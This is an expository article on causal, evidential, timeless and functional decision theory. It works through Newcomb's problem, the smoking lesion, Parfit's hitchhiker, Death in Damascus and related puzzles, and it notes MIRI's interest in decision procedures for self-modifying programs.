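# Timeless, updateless and functional decision theory as alternatives to causal decision theory

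## What do causal and evidential decision theory say, and where do they disagree?

Timeless, updateless and functional decision theory are three closely related accounts of how a rational agent should choose. People around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI, and the internet forum LessWrong did most of the work of developing them from 2009 on. On all three accounts, an agent should choose as if she were settling the output of her decision procedure everywhere it is run or predicted. The theories were mainly a response to causal decision theory (CDT), the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. CDT already had a rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. The newer theories grew out of the dispute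 between CDT and EDT, and much of the debate about them still centers on a few puzzle cases that philosophers designed so that CDT and EDT would recommend different acts.

### Two ways to read "if"

Followers of both theories maximise expected utility, which is the average value of an act's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent performs the act. They disagree about how to interpret the condition "if the agent performs the act".

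Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the difficulty with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She reasons that she'll either pass or fail, and that in both cases she has more fun if she doesn't study, so she doesn't. Her mistake is to treat passing as independent of studying, when studying changes her chance of passing. Suppose she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and 20% if she doesn't, and that passing without fun has a value of 1, failing without fun −8, passing with fun 5 and failing with fun −2. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.1 and not studying −0.6.

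Independence can be evidential or causal, though, and in the student's case the two coincide. Passing is evidentially independent of studying if learning that she studied would not change the probability that she passes. It is causally independent if studying has no influence on the result. The two differ in an example from Weirich's *Causal Decision Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which uses a coin of unknown bias. Heads on one toss is evidence for heads on the next, but the first toss does not influence the second.

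An evidential decision theorist cares about the evidential kind. She values an act a by conditioning on it, that is, by supposing that she has learned that she does a:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here the sum runs over the outcomes o, U(o) is the value of an outcome, and P(o | a) is the ordinary conditional probability, which is the probability of o and a together divided by the probability of a. (If she is certain that she won't do a, this would mean dividing by zero, so she leaves a out of consideration.) One attraction of this rule is that it needs only probability theory and not the notion of causation, which is notoriously unclear. Bertrand Russell wanted to remove the word "cause" from philosophy altogether.

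However, conditioning on an act can seem like the wrong way to decide whether to do it. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) describes an agent who can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If we learn that she took the $1, we can infer that she probably had a good reason; perhaps a man nearby is buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if we ask what would happen if she took the $1 instead of the $100, the answer is that she would be $99 poorer. Causal decision theorists think an agent should ask the second kind of question when deciding what to do.

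Judea Pearl's causal graphs give a precise way to ask it. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. To condition on an act is to treat it as a clue, so the agent revises her view of whatever produced the act and of everything else that the same causes produced. To intervene on the act, which Pearl writes do(a), is a different operation. As Yudkowsky and Soares describe it, the agent sets the act's node to a without touching any other node, then follows the arrows outward from it and recalculates each variable they reach. Every variable that isn't downstream keeps its old probability. One can picture this as cutting the arrows that lead into the act. The CDT rule is then the EDT rule with one change:

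EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o)

This is one of several formulations. In a 1972 letter to David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker suggested that an agent should use the probability of the conditional "if I were to do a, this would happen", and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the proposal in 1978. Lewis preferred to average over hypotheses about what does and doesn't depend causally on the agent's act. According to Weirich, the versions agree in all cases that meet their background assumptions, and they all agree about the cases below.

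### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the most famous of these cases, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only box B or both boxes. A predictor (someone or something that forecasts an agent's choice and acts on the forecast) has already put the million in box B if it forecast that she would take only box B, and left it empty otherwise. The predictor has been right 99% of the time. The agent knows all this, and dollars stand in for utility.

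| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An EDT agent conditions on each act in turn. If she learned that she was going to take one box, she would be 99% confident that it was full, and if she learned that she was going to take both, only 1% confident. So:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
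- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares give the first figure as $999,000 in one place, but the sum comes to $990,000.) EDT would still recommend one box if the predictor were much less accurate. With these prizes, the predictor only has to be right more than 50.05% of the time.

A CDT agent works from a graph. Something about her, call it her predisposition, lies behind both her act and the forecast. The forecast fixes the contents of box B, and the contents and her act together fix what she wins. No arrow leads from the act to the box. When she intervenes on the act she cuts its link to her predisposition, so the probability that the box is full stays at its old value, p, under both suppositions:

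- One box: p × $1,000,000
- Two boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two boxes are better by $1,000 whatever p is. She doesn't even need to know p.

She could also have reached her answer from the table alone, without using probabilities. One act dominates another when it does at least as well in every state of the world and better in some, and in each column the figure in the lower row is $1,000 larger. But dominance reasoning is only safe when the states are independent of the acts. The student who didn't want to study also had a dominance argument, and it was worthless because the states in her table depended on what she did. The two camps disagree about which kind of independence is required. The contents of box B are causally independent of the choice, but not evidentially independent of it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that dominance, as the causal theorist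 uses it, restates CDT's way of assessing options and gives no separate support for it. That seems right, at least for the argument from the table.

Another argument for taking both boxes relies less directly on the table. Schwarz, developing an idea that goes back to Nozick, imagines that a friend of the agent has seen inside box B and will signal which choice would get the agent more money. The friend will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full. The agent therefore knows what a well-informed well-wisher would tell her to do, and she can follow the advice without waiting for the signal, or even having the friend. This is uncomfortable for EDT, because an EDT agent has to say that she should take one box even though she knows that taking two would be better in light of all the facts.

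One-boxers reply that nearly everyone who took one box left with a million, and nearly everyone who took two left with a thousand. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich*, answers that the two-boxers never had a chance to get the million. The newer theories reopen this dispute. Horwich, in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, raises the underlying question about motives, which is whether we should act only for the sake of what we might bring about, or whether it's enough that an act is reliably correlated with something desirable. Philosophers have argued over this for more than fifty years without agreeing.

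### The twin and the smoker

Predictors with a 99% record are rare, but the two theories also disagree in a case without a predictor, the prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin. An agent and her twin sit in separate rooms and can't communicate, but each knows that the other reasons exactly as she does. Each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing.

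The payoffs are the ones in the Newcomb table, with the twin's choice in place of the forecast. Gibbard and Harper, and Lewis after them, pointed out that each player in effect faces a Newcomb problem. An EDT agent cooperates because her cooperating is strong evidence that her twin does the same. A CDT agent defects because her choice can't affect her twin's, and defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does.

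The two prisoners needn't be exactly alike for EDT to recommend silence. In Schwarz's version of the usual story, one prisoner is 80% confident that her partner will choose as she does. If both confess, they get five years each, and if both stay silent, they get one year each. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets eight years. Under EDT, the prisoner expects 4 years if she confesses (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0) and 2.4 if she stays silent (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8), so she stays silent. Two people with a similar upbringing and similar habits of thought could plausibly have this much confidence in each other's choices matching.

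EDT has done well so far, if the measure is money. The standard case against it is Brian Skyrms's smoking lesion problem of 1980. In an imaginary world, smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, but an arterial lesion causes people to love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. An agent must decide whether to smoke without knowing whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

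The CDT agent smokes. She either has the lesion or she doesn't, her act has no effect on that, and smoking is worth an extra $1,000 in both cases. For the EDT agent, smoking would be terrible news. If smoking is a reliable sign of the lesion, her expected values are the same as in Newcomb's problem, $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking, so she gives up a pleasure she knows is harmless. Most people find this silly, because refraining only avoids evidence about her arteries and does nothing to change their condition.

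Schwarz recounts that in the 1950s tobacco companies promoted a similar explanation, in which a common genetic cause accounted for the link between smoking and cancer. They assumed that people who believed this would keep smoking. On the face of it, EDT agents would have believed it and still quit.

Gibbard and Harper thought that no rational agent could consistently take one box and smoke, tempting as that combination is. As Yudkowsky and Soares report the argument, the two problems have the same structure. In each, a background process that the agent's physical act doesn't affect determines whether she gets the $1,000,000, and she then chooses whether to accept a sure $1,000 on top. Passing up the $1,000 because taking it would be a bad sign therefore makes sense in both problems or in neither. On this argument, an agent must either take two boxes and smoke, as CDT agents do, or take one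 box and refrain, as EDT agents do. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that these are the only options, and an agent who follows their functional decision theory takes one box and smokes.

### The tickle defence

Some defenders of EDT also deny that it has the silly result. In the chapter *Decision*, Jeffrey describes Newcomb problems as cases in which an agent sees her acts as "mere symptoms" of conditions she would promote or prevent if she could. In the early 1980s, Ellery Eells developed the defence that an agent who knows her own beliefs and desires won't see her acts that way.

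The lesion presumably leads people to smoke by giving them a craving they can notice (the "tickle"). Once the agent notices her craving, she already has evidence that she has the lesion, and her choice about smoking adds none. The craving "screens off" the act, meaning that, given the craving, the probability of cancer is the same whether or not she smokes.

Some figures from Schwarz show what difference this makes. Suppose cancer has a utility of −10 and smoking adds 1. If the agent takes smoking to mean an 80% chance of cancer and refraining a 20% chance, then smoking has an expected utility of −7 and refraining −2, so she refrains. Now suppose she notices the craving first, and the craving alone puts her chance of cancer at 80%. Smoking still has an expected utility of −7, but refraining now has −8, because it is no longer evidence against cancer. She therefore smokes, still following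 EDT.

The lesion problem only works if the agent doesn't know her own desires, which Yudkowsky and Soares agree is contrived. They add that nobody would smoke in a population of EDT agents, so there would be no correlation between smoking and the lesion. They recommend that philosophers drop the example, though they think other cases raise the same problem for EDT without the flaw.

Eells extended the defence to Newcomb's problem. The agent's beliefs and desires cause her choice, and the predictor based its prediction on them. Once she knows what they are, her choice gives her no further evidence about whether the million is in the opaque box, so she takes both boxes. On this version of the defence, EDT agents act as CDT agents do, taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking case.

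This second step is shakier. Lewis objected that some agents don't know their own beliefs and desires, and a theory of rational choice ought to cover them too. Horwich objected that even an agent who knows what she wants may not know how her wants turn into a choice, in which case the choice can still give her evidence about the forecast. Simon Huttegger, whose 2023 treatment Weirich summarises, notes that EDT and CDT may disagree if the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than the agent does. That might well be true of a predictor who is right 99% of the time, but there is no such predictor in the case of an arterial lesion that works through a craving. If so, a self-aware EDT agent could smoke because she has already felt the craving, and still take one box because the predictor has seen something in her that she hasn't. Gibbard and Harper's pairing would then fail for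 EDT, at least for some agents and some predictors.

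## Why did some theorists want an alternative to causal decision theory?

If Gibbard and Harper were right that Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem have the same structure, then anyone who wants to take one box and also smoke is confused, and there isn't much reason to look for a third theory. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, argued that the two problems differ, and he did it without assuming anything a causal decision theorist would deny. He only asked what a CDT agent would do if she could settle her choice early. (His version has chewing gum and throat abscesses in place of smoking and cancer, for the sensible reason that smoking really does cause cancer.)

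### Binding oneself in advance

Suppose a CDT agent learns that she will face Newcomb's problem next week, and the predictor hasn't examined her yet. A lawyer offers her a contract that will force her to take only box B. She signs, and would pay a great deal to do so, because the contract will cause the predictor to predict that she will take only box B and to put the million in it. The lawyer then offers a second contract that would stop her from smoking. She turns it down because it can't remove a lesion and would deprive her of a pleasure worth $1,000.

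Precommitment means binding oneself in advance to an act one wouldn't otherwise choose when the time came. A CDT agent wants to precommit in Newcomb's problem but not in the smoking case, so the two cases must differ in a way that matters even to her.

EDT agents have a similar problem in a case Yudkowsky calls Newcomb's Soda. Researchers give each participant one of two sodas at random. One produces an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and the other for vanilla. Everyone who drank the chocolate soda will get $1,000,000 after the study, and anyone who eats vanilla ice cream gets $1,000. In the past, 90% of the people who chose each flavour had drunk the matching soda. After drinking her soda, an EDT agent expects $900,000 from choosing chocolate ice cream and $101,000 from choosing vanilla, so she eats chocolate. But if she had to choose before drinking it, her choice would be no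 evidence about which soda she would get, and she would commit to vanilla for the extra $1,000.

Yudkowsky put both problems to four friends who hadn't heard of Newcomb's problem. Three of them took one box, and all four settled on vanilla, though one first said chocolate. He admits that four friends are a small sample, but neither CDT nor EDT recommends both taking one box and choosing vanilla, as three of them did.

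Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem supports the same argument without the mysterious boxes. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine on arrival and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the deal but can tell with 99% accuracy whether someone is lying. The agent values her life at $1,000,000.

Once the agent is in the city, paying only makes her $1,000 poorer, so a CDT agent won't pay. An EDT agent won't pay either, because she already knows she has survived and paying gives her no further evidence of it. If they foresee this, neither can honestly promise the money. An agent who makes the promise but wouldn't keep it has a 99% chance of dying, an expected loss of $990,000. An agent who would keep it has a 1% chance of dying because the driver misreads her, and otherwise pays $1,000, for an expected loss of $10,990.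 Both the CDT agent and the EDT agent would gladly sign an enforceable contract in the desert.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had. Contracts cost money and take foresight, and a hitchhiker in the desert may have no way to make one. Yudkowsky and Soares also concede that moral feeling may be affecting our view of the case, since the agent who refuses to pay betrays someone who saved her life. This worry seems real, because many people who would pay the driver would still take both boxes if they could see that both were full, although the two choices have the same structure.

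The causal theorist has a good reply, which Yudkowsky states himself. When Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast, he expected his wishes to change once he heard the Sirens, but the CDT agent's wishes never change. She still prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000, as she did last week. She chooses the act with the best effects both before and after the forecast, but her choice can affect less afterwards. A contract signed beforehand influences the forecast, and a later decision doesn't. In the same way, a contract in the desert gets her a ride, while handing over cash in the city gets her nothing.

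Yudkowsky argues that we should judge decisions by their outcomes. In Newcomb's problem, someone who resolved last week to take one box and someone who decides on the spot both receive the million, so the timing of the decision makes no difference. A causal theorist will reply that only the early decider brought about her million. The two sides already disagreed about whether only outcomes should count, and Yudkowsky grants that he hasn't yet shown that they should. It's hard to see how an argument from precommitment alone could show it.

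### Earlier attempts to close the gap

Philosophers had noticed well before 2010 that a good plan can include bad acts. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit argued that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. In one example, a robber threatens a man's children to make him open a safe, and the man takes a drug that leaves him temporarily insensible to threats. Taking the drug is rational, but what he does under its influence is still irrational. A causal theorist can likewise say that the hitchhiker would be wise to turn herself into someone who pays, but would be acting irrationally when she paid.

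David Gauthier rejected this split between rational dispositions and rational acts. His "constrained maximiser" cooperates with people whom she expects to cooperate in return, even when she could gain by cheating them. Other people can often tell what she is like, so they offer her bargains that they wouldn't offer a cheat. Gauthier held that because it is rational to have this disposition, it is also rational to act on it. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) credit his later work with the idea of choosing a whole policy, a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make.

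Edward McClennen illustrated the problem with a game. Row moves first and can either trust Column or play safe, and Column can then keep faith or exploit. If Row trusts and Column keeps faith, Row gets 4 and Column gets 3. If Row trusts and Column exploits, Row gets 1 and Column gets 4. If Row plays safe and Column exploits, each gets 2. Column does better by exploiting whatever Row does, and Row can see this, so Row plays safe and they get 2 each. Column might give up 0.2 for a device that forces her to keep faith, and end up with 2.8. McClennen's "resolute" chooser resolves to keep faith and does so without the device, and so gets 3. But as Yudkowsky notes, Column's private resolution may not reassure Row. Newcomb's predictor is special because she can see such resolutions.

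Douglas Hofstadter and Gary Drescher gave arguments that don't depend on promises or plans. Hofstadter's "superrational" players cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma because each expects the other to reason to the same conclusion. Yudkowsky presents timeless decision theory as a formal version of this idea. Drescher argued in *Good and Real* (2006) that an act can be a means to something it doesn't cause, and he applied this to a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent.

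### A theory that a machine would keep

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studied these puzzles because they expected that machines might one day make decisions far more consequential than any person's, and they wanted to define exactly what makes a decision good before anyone built such a machine. Soares and Fallenstein consider the objection that a sufficiently intelligent machine could fix its own decision procedure. They reply that a machine built on CDT would start to fix it but would deliberately leave part of the problem in place.

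Some theorists describe a program that will play the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each copy gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. At time 1, the program may rewrite its own code. At time 2, someone copies it. At time 3, each copy may rewrite itself, and at time 4 they play.

At time 1, a program that follows CDT rewrites itself to cooperate, because the rewrite will cause both later copies to cooperate and it prefers the payoff of 2 for mutual cooperation to the payoff of 1 for mutual defection. If it misses that chance, it won't rewrite itself at time 3. By then the other copy is a twin whose choice it can't affect, so it prefers to defect. The program would make a change at time 1 that it would refuse to make at time 3, although its goals are the same.

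Yudkowsky calls a decision procedure "reflectively inconsistent" if an agent who uses it wishes she had a different one. According to Soares and Fallenstein, a CDT agent would want a procedure that does well against predictors who examine her from now on, but that still treats every earlier forecast as a fixed fact, as CDT does.

They think this remainder is dangerous. Suppose a criminal has already stolen the program's original code. He can plant a virus that will cost him and the program $150 million each unless the program pays him $100 million within a day, but he'll only do it if he is confident that the program will pay. The program learns all this and has a chance to rewrite itself so that it would never pay. If it follows CDT, it declines, because the criminal is studying the old code and changing the new code can't change what he finds there. The program might even pay up to $49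 million to avoid the change, because if the virus arrives anyway, a program that can't pay loses $150 million and one that can pay loses only $100 million.

These problems are less far-fetched for software than for people. People can't rewrite themselves as easily, and nobody has a copy of their source code, so a philosopher of human choice could treat the problems as a curiosity. Soares and Fallenstein point out that the predictor needn't be perfect, and that programmers who know a system well might be able to predict its choices with 90% accuracy.

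Some causal theorists accept that CDT has this feature but deny that it is a fault. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, both Burgess and the philosopher James Joyce hold that it can be rational to want to act differently in future and also rational not to do so when the time comes. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to reserve the word "rational" for procedures that we should keep using according to our best theory of rationality, but this is a choice about terminology that Burgess and Joyce don't have to accept.

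Yudkowsky himself gives a counterexample to the general principle that wanting to be rid of a decision procedure is enough to condemn it. A superintelligence shows a parent two boxes, with $1,000 in box A and $2,000 in box B, and will kill her daughter unless she chooses by alphabetical order. It reads her thoughts, so taking box A in order to save the child doesn't count. Any sane parent who could rewrite herself to choose alphabetically would do so at once, but that is no argument against weighing the consequences of one's acts. Yudkowsky therefore limits the principle to problems where only the choice matters, not how the agent arrived at it. He thinks Newcomb's problem meets this condition.

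Gibbard and Harper thought Newcomb's problem was more like the case of the two labelled boxes. If someone predicts behaviour well and pays for irrational choices, they wrote, "irrationality will be richly rewarded." In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz also calls taking both boxes rational, even though it usually leaves people poorer.

### Paying not to know

Economists usually hold that a rational agent can't expect free information to leave her worse off, because she could always ignore it. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent who can't ignore it. If the boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, an EDT agent who sees a full box B will take both, since she already knows the million is there. A predictor who understands this will leave box B empty. The agent would therefore pay for a blindfold. If the predictor forecasts what she will do with the blindfold on, she takes one box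 and expects $990,000, compared with $11,000 without it.

This is mainly an argument against EDT. A CDT agent takes both boxes whether or not she can see into them, so the blindfold is worth nothing to her. But suppose a blackmailer targets only people who will read his letter and pay. A CDT agent who would pay should be willing to spend money on becoming unreachable, which comes close to paying not to learn something. She could reply that ignorance helps her only by changing what the blackmailer does, which is an ordinary causal effect. Similarly, it doesn't seem irrational to leave your phone at home so that your boss can't ask you to work.

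### Death in Damascus

In the cases so far, the CDT agent knew what she wanted to do when the time came. In a story that Gibbard and Harper made famous, she can't decide. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death says he will come for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus, because their appointment was in Aleppo.

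Yudkowsky and Soares turn this into a decision problem. Death has already written a city in his appointment book, based on a perfect forecast of where the agent will be. If she goes to the other city, she lives, which is worth $1,000,000 to her. Fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000.

| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | $999,000 | −$1,000 |

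The forecast is perfect, so she will end up with either $0 or −$1,000. It seems obvious that she should stay and save the money. But a CDT agent treats Death's location as something her choice can't affect, so she uses all four figures in her calculation. Suppose she is 90% sure that she'll stay, and so 90% sure that Death will come to Damascus. Staying then has an expected utility of $100,000 and fleeing has $899,000, so she decides to flee. But once she has decided to flee, she expects Death in Aleppo and staying looks better, so either decision gives her a reason to switch to the other.

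Jeffrey had suggested that an agent should only choose an act she can ratify, meaning one that would still look best to her once she had decided on it. Neither act passes this test. Joyce proposed a way out, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) goes through it step by step with smaller stakes. The agent's own calculation is evidence about what she will do, and therefore about where Death will be. When fleeing looks better, she should become somewhat more confident that she'll flee, without becoming certain, and then calculate again, repeating this until the calculation gives her no reason to revise.

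If q is her probability that Death goes to Damascus, she stops when the two acts have the same expected utility:

(1 − q) × $1,000,000 = q × $1,000,000 − $1,000

This gives q = 0.5005, so she ends up 50.05% confident that she'll stay, and each option seems worth $499,500.

Causal theorists disagree about what she should do then. Joyce says she may do either or toss a coin, while Frank Arntzenius thinks CDT only determines what she should believe at this point. Soares and Levinstein suppose that she uses a mental coin with the same odds. Death has foreseen how it will land, so she dies anyway, and nearly half the time she has also spent $1,000 on the journey.

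Arif Ahmed made this look much worse by adding an offer to sell the agent a truly random coin for $1. Death can't predict how the coin will land, so if she lets it decide, she has a 50% chance of living. With the stakes above, the coin gives her an expected $499,499, after its price and an even chance of having to pay for the journey. A CDT agent calculates this figure correctly but refuses to buy, because she values going without the coin at $499,500. That is an overestimate of about half a million dollars, since without the coin she is certain to die.

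Gibbard and Harper did not regard the instability as a defect. Any reason the man has to think he'll go to Aleppo is a reason to think he'd live longer in Damascus. A causal theorist can add that the appointment book is already written, so one of the two cities is safe tonight, but the man doesn't know which and a coin won't help him find out. This position is coherent, but it is an odd thing to tell someone who knows that people with the coin survive half the time and people without it never do.

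Soares and Levinstein allow that some other version of CDT might recommend the coin, so they offer a case that is harder for CDT to handle. The agent can stay in Damascus or travel to Aleppo for free, and surviving is worth $1,000 to her. She can also pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If she dies there, she gets a conversation with the gods worth $1,501, for a net gain of $500. If she survives there, she loses $1 overall. Death will be wherever she goes, so she would gain $500 by climbing and nothing by choosing either city. Yet for any fixed location of Death, she would do better in one of the cities than on the mountain. Every standard version of CDT therefore rules out the climb as a dominated option.

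### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

The case of meeting Death in a market is unrealistic, and in Newcomb's problem the CDT agent still gains $1,000. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) wanted a case in which she gives up her own money when she could have kept it, because other people would then have a motive to put her in that position.

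A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 into each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Both believe her predictions are right 75% of the time, and the buyer has no way to randomise. Whichever box he takes has a 25% chance of containing $3, so he pays $1 for something worth 75 cents on average. He should buy nothing, as an EDT agent would.

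A CDT agent can buy one of two boxes for $1, or buy neither. The seller has already predicted his choice and put $3 in each box she predicted he would not take. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be his probabilities that she predicted box 1, box 2 and neither. Box 1 then contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 50% or more. Since he treats the contents as unaffected by his choice, he values that box at $1.50 or more and expects a profit of at least 50 cents. Once he has picked it, he realises that the seller probably predicted his choice and left the box empty.

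They then turn the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her 20 cents. The buyer knows he will buy a box on Tuesday, and he can't commit on Monday to refusing. He expects that purchase to lose him 25 cents on average, so he pays the 20 cents, though he could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

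Oesterheld and Conitzer consider several replies, including that a causal theorist might say nobody could predict him well enough to run the scheme. But the seller only has to do slightly better than chance. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3, and the buyer will still buy and will lose about 5 cents on average. People are bad at being unpredictable. By October 2020, an online rock-paper-scissors program had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds against people and won 61% more often than it lost. And if the buyer is a deterministic computer program, anyone who has its code can predict it perfectly.

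If the seller can't predict a coin toss, a buyer makes a profit by tossing a coin to choose between the boxes. However, standard CDT never requires him to do so. When two options look equally good, it permits a toss, but it also permits him to take whichever box comes first in the alphabet. The seller can also watch for coins and empty both boxes if she sees one. A CDT buyer then won't toss it, because tossing it would cause him to lose the $3, and he faces the original problem again.

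A causal theorist could also revise CDT so that it gives the right answer here and still recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Some versions attempt this by requiring the buyer to randomise when no single choice is stable. Alternatively, the theorist could dismiss the case as irrelevant or accept the loss. Accepting it would fit with what Burgess and Joyce say about precommitment, since the buyer who pays on Monday is guarding against a choice that he will think rational on Tuesday. The theorist would then have to defend paying a stranger 20 cents for that protection.

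## How do timeless and updateless decision theory reach a decision?

Like a CDT agent, an agent using timeless decision theory (TDT) draws a causal graph, intervenes on one node and works out what follows. But the TDT agent intervenes on the result of the calculation that leads to her act, rather than on the physical act itself. In his 2009 post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky says you should choose as though you controlled the output of the computation you are carrying out, and of every other copy or simulation of it.

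This means putting a calculation into a causal graph, although such graphs normally contain things like rain and wet pavements. Yudkowsky's initial reason for doing this has nothing to do with decisions.

### Being unsure about arithmetic

In his 2010 manuscript, Yudkowsky imagines one calculator in Mongolia and another on Neptune. Both will multiply 678 by 987 at the same moment, and they are too far apart for a signal to pass between them in time. An engineer has checked every transistor in both machines and is sure they work. She hasn't done the multiplication, but someone she trusts has told her that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and she gives each a 50% chance.

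An ordinary causal graph would now mislead her. In such a graph, once she knows the full starting state of two machines that don't interact, whatever she still doesn't know about one is independent of what she doesn't know about the other. She would therefore have to give a 25% chance to Mongolia showing the first number while Neptune shows the second. But she wouldn't pay ten cents for a ticket that wins $100 if that happens. She would happily pay $2 for a ticket that wins $2.10 if Mongolia shows the first number or Neptune shows the second, because one of those is bound to happen.

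The engineer is missing a fact of arithmetic, and she can't learn it by examining the transistors unless she also does the multiplication. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the answer, with an arrow to each screen. The node represents her ignorance of the answer, not a physical influence of numbers on the world. In the graph, that ignorance behaves exactly as ignorance about a common physical cause would.

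Yudkowsky defends assigning probabilities to the value of a product, which some statisticians would say makes no sense because a product is a fixed number. He replies that people sometimes have to bet on such things. Anyone choosing between gambles on the answer must weigh the two possibilities somehow, and if she is sensible, her weights will behave like probabilities.

He also separates a computation from an algorithm. "Multiply by 987" is an algorithm, and its result depends on its input. "Multiply 678 by 987" is a computation, because its inputs are filled in and it can have only one result. Only computations get nodes. Two copies of an agent who see different things run the same algorithm on different inputs, so they perform different computations.

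### Newcomb's problem with one more node

Yudkowsky imagines a chooser named Andy, whose mind runs on a computer, so someone can copy it exactly. At 7 a.m. the predictor copies Andy and his surroundings and runs the copy through the whole experiment. It puts the million in box B only if the copy takes one box. At 8 a.m. the original Andy chooses. The predictor has finished by then, so a causal theorist recommends taking both boxes.

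A TDT agent in Andy's place would reason as follows:

1. Start from the CDT graph, with Andy's state at 7 a.m. in place of the predisposition and the copy's choice in place of the forecast.
2. Add a node for the result of Andy's decision computation, with arrows to the copy's choice and to Andy's own. It plays the same part as the product of 678 and 987, and the two choices play the part of the screens.
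3. Hold fixed whatever Andy knows about his starting state, which determines what computation he is running. The new node then stands only for what that computation will return.
4. Set the new node to "one box" and follow the arrows. The copy takes one box, the predictor fills box B, and Andy leaves with $1,000,000. Then set it to "both boxes". The copy takes both, the predictor leaves box B empty, and Andy leaves with $1,000.

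Andy's computation compares the two figures and returns "one box", and it does so both in the copy and in the original. In the style of the earlier formulas, with C for the result of the agent's decision computation, the rule is:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(C = a)) × U(o)

C is the result of the same computation that evaluates the formula, so the program has to refer to itself. Yudkowsky would do this with a construction from mathematical logic, like the one Gödel used to make a formula refer to itself.

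The predictor can work without a perfect copy of Andy. When Gauss was a schoolboy, his teacher supposedly told him to add the numbers from 1 to 100, and he saw that the answer was 5,050 without adding them one by one. A predictor could likewise find a short route to the answer that Andy will reach by a long one. It could also ignore most of Andy's circumstances. If the walls of his room are green and the predictor has only studied Andys in rooms of other colours, it can still be confident, because the colour of the walls doesn't affect which boxes people choose.

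For a predictor who is right 99% of the time, Yudkowsky changes the graph slightly by drawing an arrow from Andy's computation to the forecast, with a 99% chance that the two agree. The calculation then favours taking one box, as it did for the EDT agent. He calls this method "somewhat ad-hoc" and says that someone should replace it if it ever leads to plainly inconsistent beliefs. He also put off a full formal statement of the algorithm because he wanted to add some steps related to Jeffrey's idea of ratifiability.

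### Is the new graph more accurate?

A causal theorist can accept everything about the calculators and still ask why an agent should use this graph to choose. Yudkowsky answers that causal theorists already use it to reason about other people's choices. Bob, a causal theorist, watches a thousand people play Newcomb's game. When he sees someone take one box, he correctly expects the box to be full. When his own turn comes, he treats his choice as though it had no cause and no connection with the forecast, and Yudkowsky asks why he should think he is a special case.

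Bob's mistake could cost him money. Suppose the predictor has filled box B in 63 of the last 100 games, and Bob takes 63% as his own chance of a full box. Someone adds a third button, which takes both boxes and also stakes $100 on box B being full, returning $500 if it is. Bob calculates that the side bet is worth $215 on average, so he presses the button. But the predictor foresaw that he would take both boxes, so box B is empty and he loses his $100 stake.

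Yudkowsky admits that Bob can avoid this by working out his own decision before he makes it. A CDT agent who revises her beliefs as she deliberates, as Joyce recommends, would do that and turn down the bet, though she would still take both boxes. So the third button is a problem for CDT agents who don't revise their beliefs this way, rather than for CDT itself.

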